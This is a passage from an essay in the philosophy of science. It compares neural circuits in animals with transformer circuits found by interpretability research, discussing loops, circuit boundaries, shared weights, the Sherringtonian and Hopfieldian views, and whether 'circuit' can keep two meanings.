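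Matching the two kinds of circuit doesn't remove a formal difference between them. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as part of a directed acyclic graph, in which no path leads back to where it started. This definition suits a single pass through a transformer, but it would exclude the crab's stomach circuits and the fly's compass, which both contain loops.

Loops also make experiments harder to interpret. Suppose neuron X excites both Y and an interneuron, and the interneuron inhibits Y. Strengthening the interneuron's effect should make Y less active. But if Y also excites X, this is what can happen:

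1. Stronger inhibition makes Y less active.
2. X gets less excitation from Y, so the interneuron gets less from X.
3. The inhibition of Y weakens, and Y recovers.
4. X and the interneuron recover too, and the cycle starts again.

The experimenter expected a steady fall and sees an oscillation, although the interneuron is doing just what the hypothesis said. Within one pass through a transformer, changing a component can't come back round to affect that component, so patching avoids this particular confusion. (When the model generates text, its output does become part of its next input, and the loop returns.)

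We can draw a neural loop without cycles by giving each neuron a separate copy for each moment. One arrow then runs from neuron X to a copy of neuron Y a few milliseconds later, and another runs from that copy to a still later copy of X. The resulting graph fits the transformer definition, but it shows the same synapse repeatedly.

Neither kind of circuit has a natural boundary. Sherrington suspected that the simple reflex was "a purely abstract conception", because all parts of the nervous system are connected. In a transformer, every component can pass information to every later one. Researchers in both fields decide where a circuit ends according to the behaviour they want to explain and how closely they want to explain it.

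Anatomy sometimes helps biologists draw a circuit's boundary. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1962 that we can study the parts of a system separately if the interactions within each part are much stronger than the interactions between parts. The worm's pharynx fits this description well, but little in a transformer is so isolated. The 30-head community in GPT-2 small is a real grouping, but a statistical procedure identified it, and no clear gap separates it from the rest of the model. A transformer circuit's boundary is therefore looser than the pharynx's, and several boundaries may be equally good, as in the repeated searches. It is worse than the best boundaries in biology, but I see no reason to call it a different kind of boundary.

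### One set of weights at every position

Each of our legs has its own copy of the knee-jerk circuit, and damage to one leaves the other working. A transformer instead uses one set of weights for the whole text. In a 1,000-token passage, GPT-2 small's previous-token head uses the same four matrices at all 1,000 positions. Image classifiers like InceptionV1 similarly apply one curve detector across the whole picture, whereas an animal's visual cortex has separate cells for separate parts of the visual field.

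This makes it unclear whether a node in a transformer circuit is a head or a head at one position. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used a head at one position for the two-name task. Patching a head at one position leaves it working normally at the others, but editing its weights changes it at every position.

The closest neural equivalent is a graph with a copy of each neuron for each moment. Silencing a neuron for a tenth of a second is like patching a head at one position, and killing the neuron is like deleting the head. But a neuron carries state from one moment to the next, whereas a head has no state of its own and can process all the positions of a prompt at once.

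Neuroscientists also use "circuit" for a pattern that occurs many times, such as the "canonical microcircuit", a scheme of connections between types of excitatory and inhibitory neurons in the layers of the cortex. Haueis and Margulies explain that its supporters think this scheme repeats across cortical areas and species, though whether it holds for all mammals is an open question. Each copy of a pattern in a brain consists of different cells and can learn something different. A transformer uses a single copy of each head at every position, so whatever the head learns at one position applies at all the others.

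The two kinds of circuit are physically quite unlike each other, but they differ less if we describe only the computation. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* calls the entities in a deep network "medium-independent", meaning that only their role in the computation matters, not their material. The algorithmic version of a Sherringtonian explanation also leaves out the material. At that level, the explanation of a reflex is the same whether two legs have separate circuits or both use one circuit in turn.

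### How Sherringtonian is circuit analysis?

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied Barack and Krakauer's two views to language models. They describe mechanistic interpretability as Sherringtonian because it explains a network through neurons, circuits and node-to-node connections. A later talk, *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, repeats the comparison. They present their own approach as the Hopfieldian alternative. They give a model prompts that bring out a concept such as honesty, record its activity, and use a linear model to find a direction in that activity that tracks the concept. They can then measure the activity along that direction or shift it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the approach scored 18.1 percentage points higher than the model's ordinary answers.

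The term "circuit" fits the nodes of a transformer circuit. Mover heads, inhibition heads and previous-token heads each have a specific function, and researchers explain the model's behaviour by showing which heads feed into which, in a kind of diagram that a physiologist would recognise.

The Sherringtonian view fits the edges of a transformer circuit much less well. In that view, a connection has a single weight, whereas an edge in a transformer carries a vector through a shared space. Merullo and colleagues redirected the mover head's attention just by moving the inhibition signal along its channel. The explanation depends on the signal's position in a space, as in the Hopfieldian view.

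Rotation distinguishes the Sherringtonian view from the Hopfieldian one. The residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour, so no single coordinate can be essential to the explanation. Hopfieldians similarly expect the path of a neural population's activity in the brain to look the same whichever of its neurons an experimenter samples. Activations inside an MLP can't be rotated this way without changing the model's behaviour. Circuit analysis is therefore Sherringtonian about the components and more or less Hopfieldian about what passes between them.

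We also use the two to answer different questions about the same channel. We can predict which name the mover head will avoid from the signal's position along the line alone. We need the mover head's query matrix to explain why that position matters, and the heads that wrote the signal to explain how it got there. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends combining levels in this way, considering behaviour, connections, population codes and single neurons together.

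Zou and colleagues' objection to circuits goes beyond the label. They doubt that circuits can fully explain neural networks, even in principle. Residual networks seem to refine their answers gradually from layer to layer, and they often survive the removal of a whole layer. Studies of language models have found similar results. Zou and colleagues consider these findings incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

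The evidence does count against the view that each behaviour depends on a single chain of components and fails if any one of them is removed. But circuits can include backups, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and a model that still handles ordinary text after losing a layer may have lost some specific abilities. The shared stream helps explain the robustness, because later components can still read whatever the remaining ones have written. So the objection is another reason to include the stream in the explanation, but not a good reason to leave out the components.

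Attention in a transformer computes by rapidly changing the connections between nodes, since it determines anew at every token which positions to connect. This refutes, for transformers, a common argument against Sherringtonian explanations of thought: that all computing must happen inside the nodes because nobody has described a way to compute by rapidly changing the connections between them. It doesn't settle whether brains do anything comparable.

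### Knowing the weights exactly

We know a transformer's connections much better than a brain's, which is a difficulty for the view that transformer circuits are less real than neural ones. A virtual weight has an exact size and sign and stays fixed once training ends, whereas a connectome leaves a synapse's strength, and often its sign, uncertain. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* lists access to all the weights as one of interpretability's main advantages over neuroscience. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) adds that researchers can record every artificial neuron's response to as many inputs as they like.

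A transformer's code also specifies every route by which one component can influence another. Parker names several things that physiologists may need to add to the usual account of a neural circuit, including plasticity, variability between animals, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and ephaptic signals, which pass between neurons through electric fields rather than synapses. None of these has an obvious counterpart in a trained transformer. Its weights don't change as it runs, and every copy of GPT-2 small is the same.

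These points show that virtual weights are no less definite than synapses, but not that the two are the same kind of thing. A virtual weight can be exact and still be useless to the model, as many interference weights are, and it is exact only for a given choice of components or features.

Complete knowledge of the parts has also turned out to be less helpful than one might have hoped. By about 1980, physiologists had a standard list of requirements for understanding a neural circuit:

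- identify the cells
- identify the connections between them
- measure the properties of the cells and synapses
- build a model from this information and check that it behaves like the real circuit

Parker calls the conventional criteria reductionist and warns of problems with the experiments and concepts behind them. Transformers make the problem with the criteria clear, because every transformer meets them as soon as its training ends, before anyone understands how it works. The model file supplies what the first three criteria require, and running the file fully satisfies the fourth.

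*Causal Circuit Explanations of Behavior* quotes a 1976 passage in which the biologist Richard Dawkins imagined "the neurophysiologist's nirvana", a complete wiring diagram with every synapse labelled as excitatory or inhibitory and a record of every impulse. He argued that this wouldn't amount to understanding, because nobody could hold so much detail in their head. Researchers who study transformers have had this level of detail for years, and they search for circuits because it isn't enough. A circuit has to leave out most of the detail, whether it explains the knee-jerk reflex or induction in a transformer, and this is the most important thing the two kinds of circuit have in common.

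### One word with two meanings

Haueis and Margulies don't discuss transformers, but they offer a way to decide whether it is a mistake to use one word for both kinds of circuit. They judge a scientific concept by what researchers want to do with it, such as describe, classify, explain or predict. A new concept succeeds if it picks out a property that matters for that goal and other researchers can apply it in new settings.

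"Circuit" clearly meets the second condition, since the term was applied first to spinal cords, then to image classifiers and later to language models. Whether it meets the first is less certain. Faithfulness is easy to measure, but two circuits with little overlap can both be faithful, so it isn't yet clear that faithfulness alone identifies something that matters for explanation. Experiments in which researchers predict the effect of a new intervention give better grounds for using the term.

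Haueis and Margulies see three possibilities when a term acquires a second meaning: the new meaning may just add detail to the old one, the two may conflict, or both can stay because they serve different purposes. Their example is "hierarchy" in the brain. Traditionally, a visual area ranks higher if it represents more abstract information, but on a newer meaning, an area ranks higher if it has more influence over the rest of the network. The two meanings conflict for visual area V4, which is in the middle of the traditional hierarchy but among the most central areas in the whole brain on the newer measures.

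The last option suits "circuit" best. A neuroscientist who traces a reflex wants to know which cells and synapses produce it, while someone who prunes a language model's edges wants a small part of the computation that reproduces a behaviour on certain inputs. Both aims are reasonable, and they are compatible. People go wrong when they take evidence for one as evidence for the other, for instance by reading a pruned edge as a missing synapse. Haueis and Margulies similarly conclude that researchers who keep both meanings of "hierarchy" should stop talking as if there were only one.

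They also say that a concept should be given up when it persistently fails at its main purpose even after the methods improve. They think "cortical column" has reached that point as a name for the basic building block of the cortex, after some seven decades of trying. Researchers have studied transformer circuits for about five years, so it's too early to know whether the circuits' non-uniqueness is a lasting failure of the same sort or will go away with better units and stricter tests.
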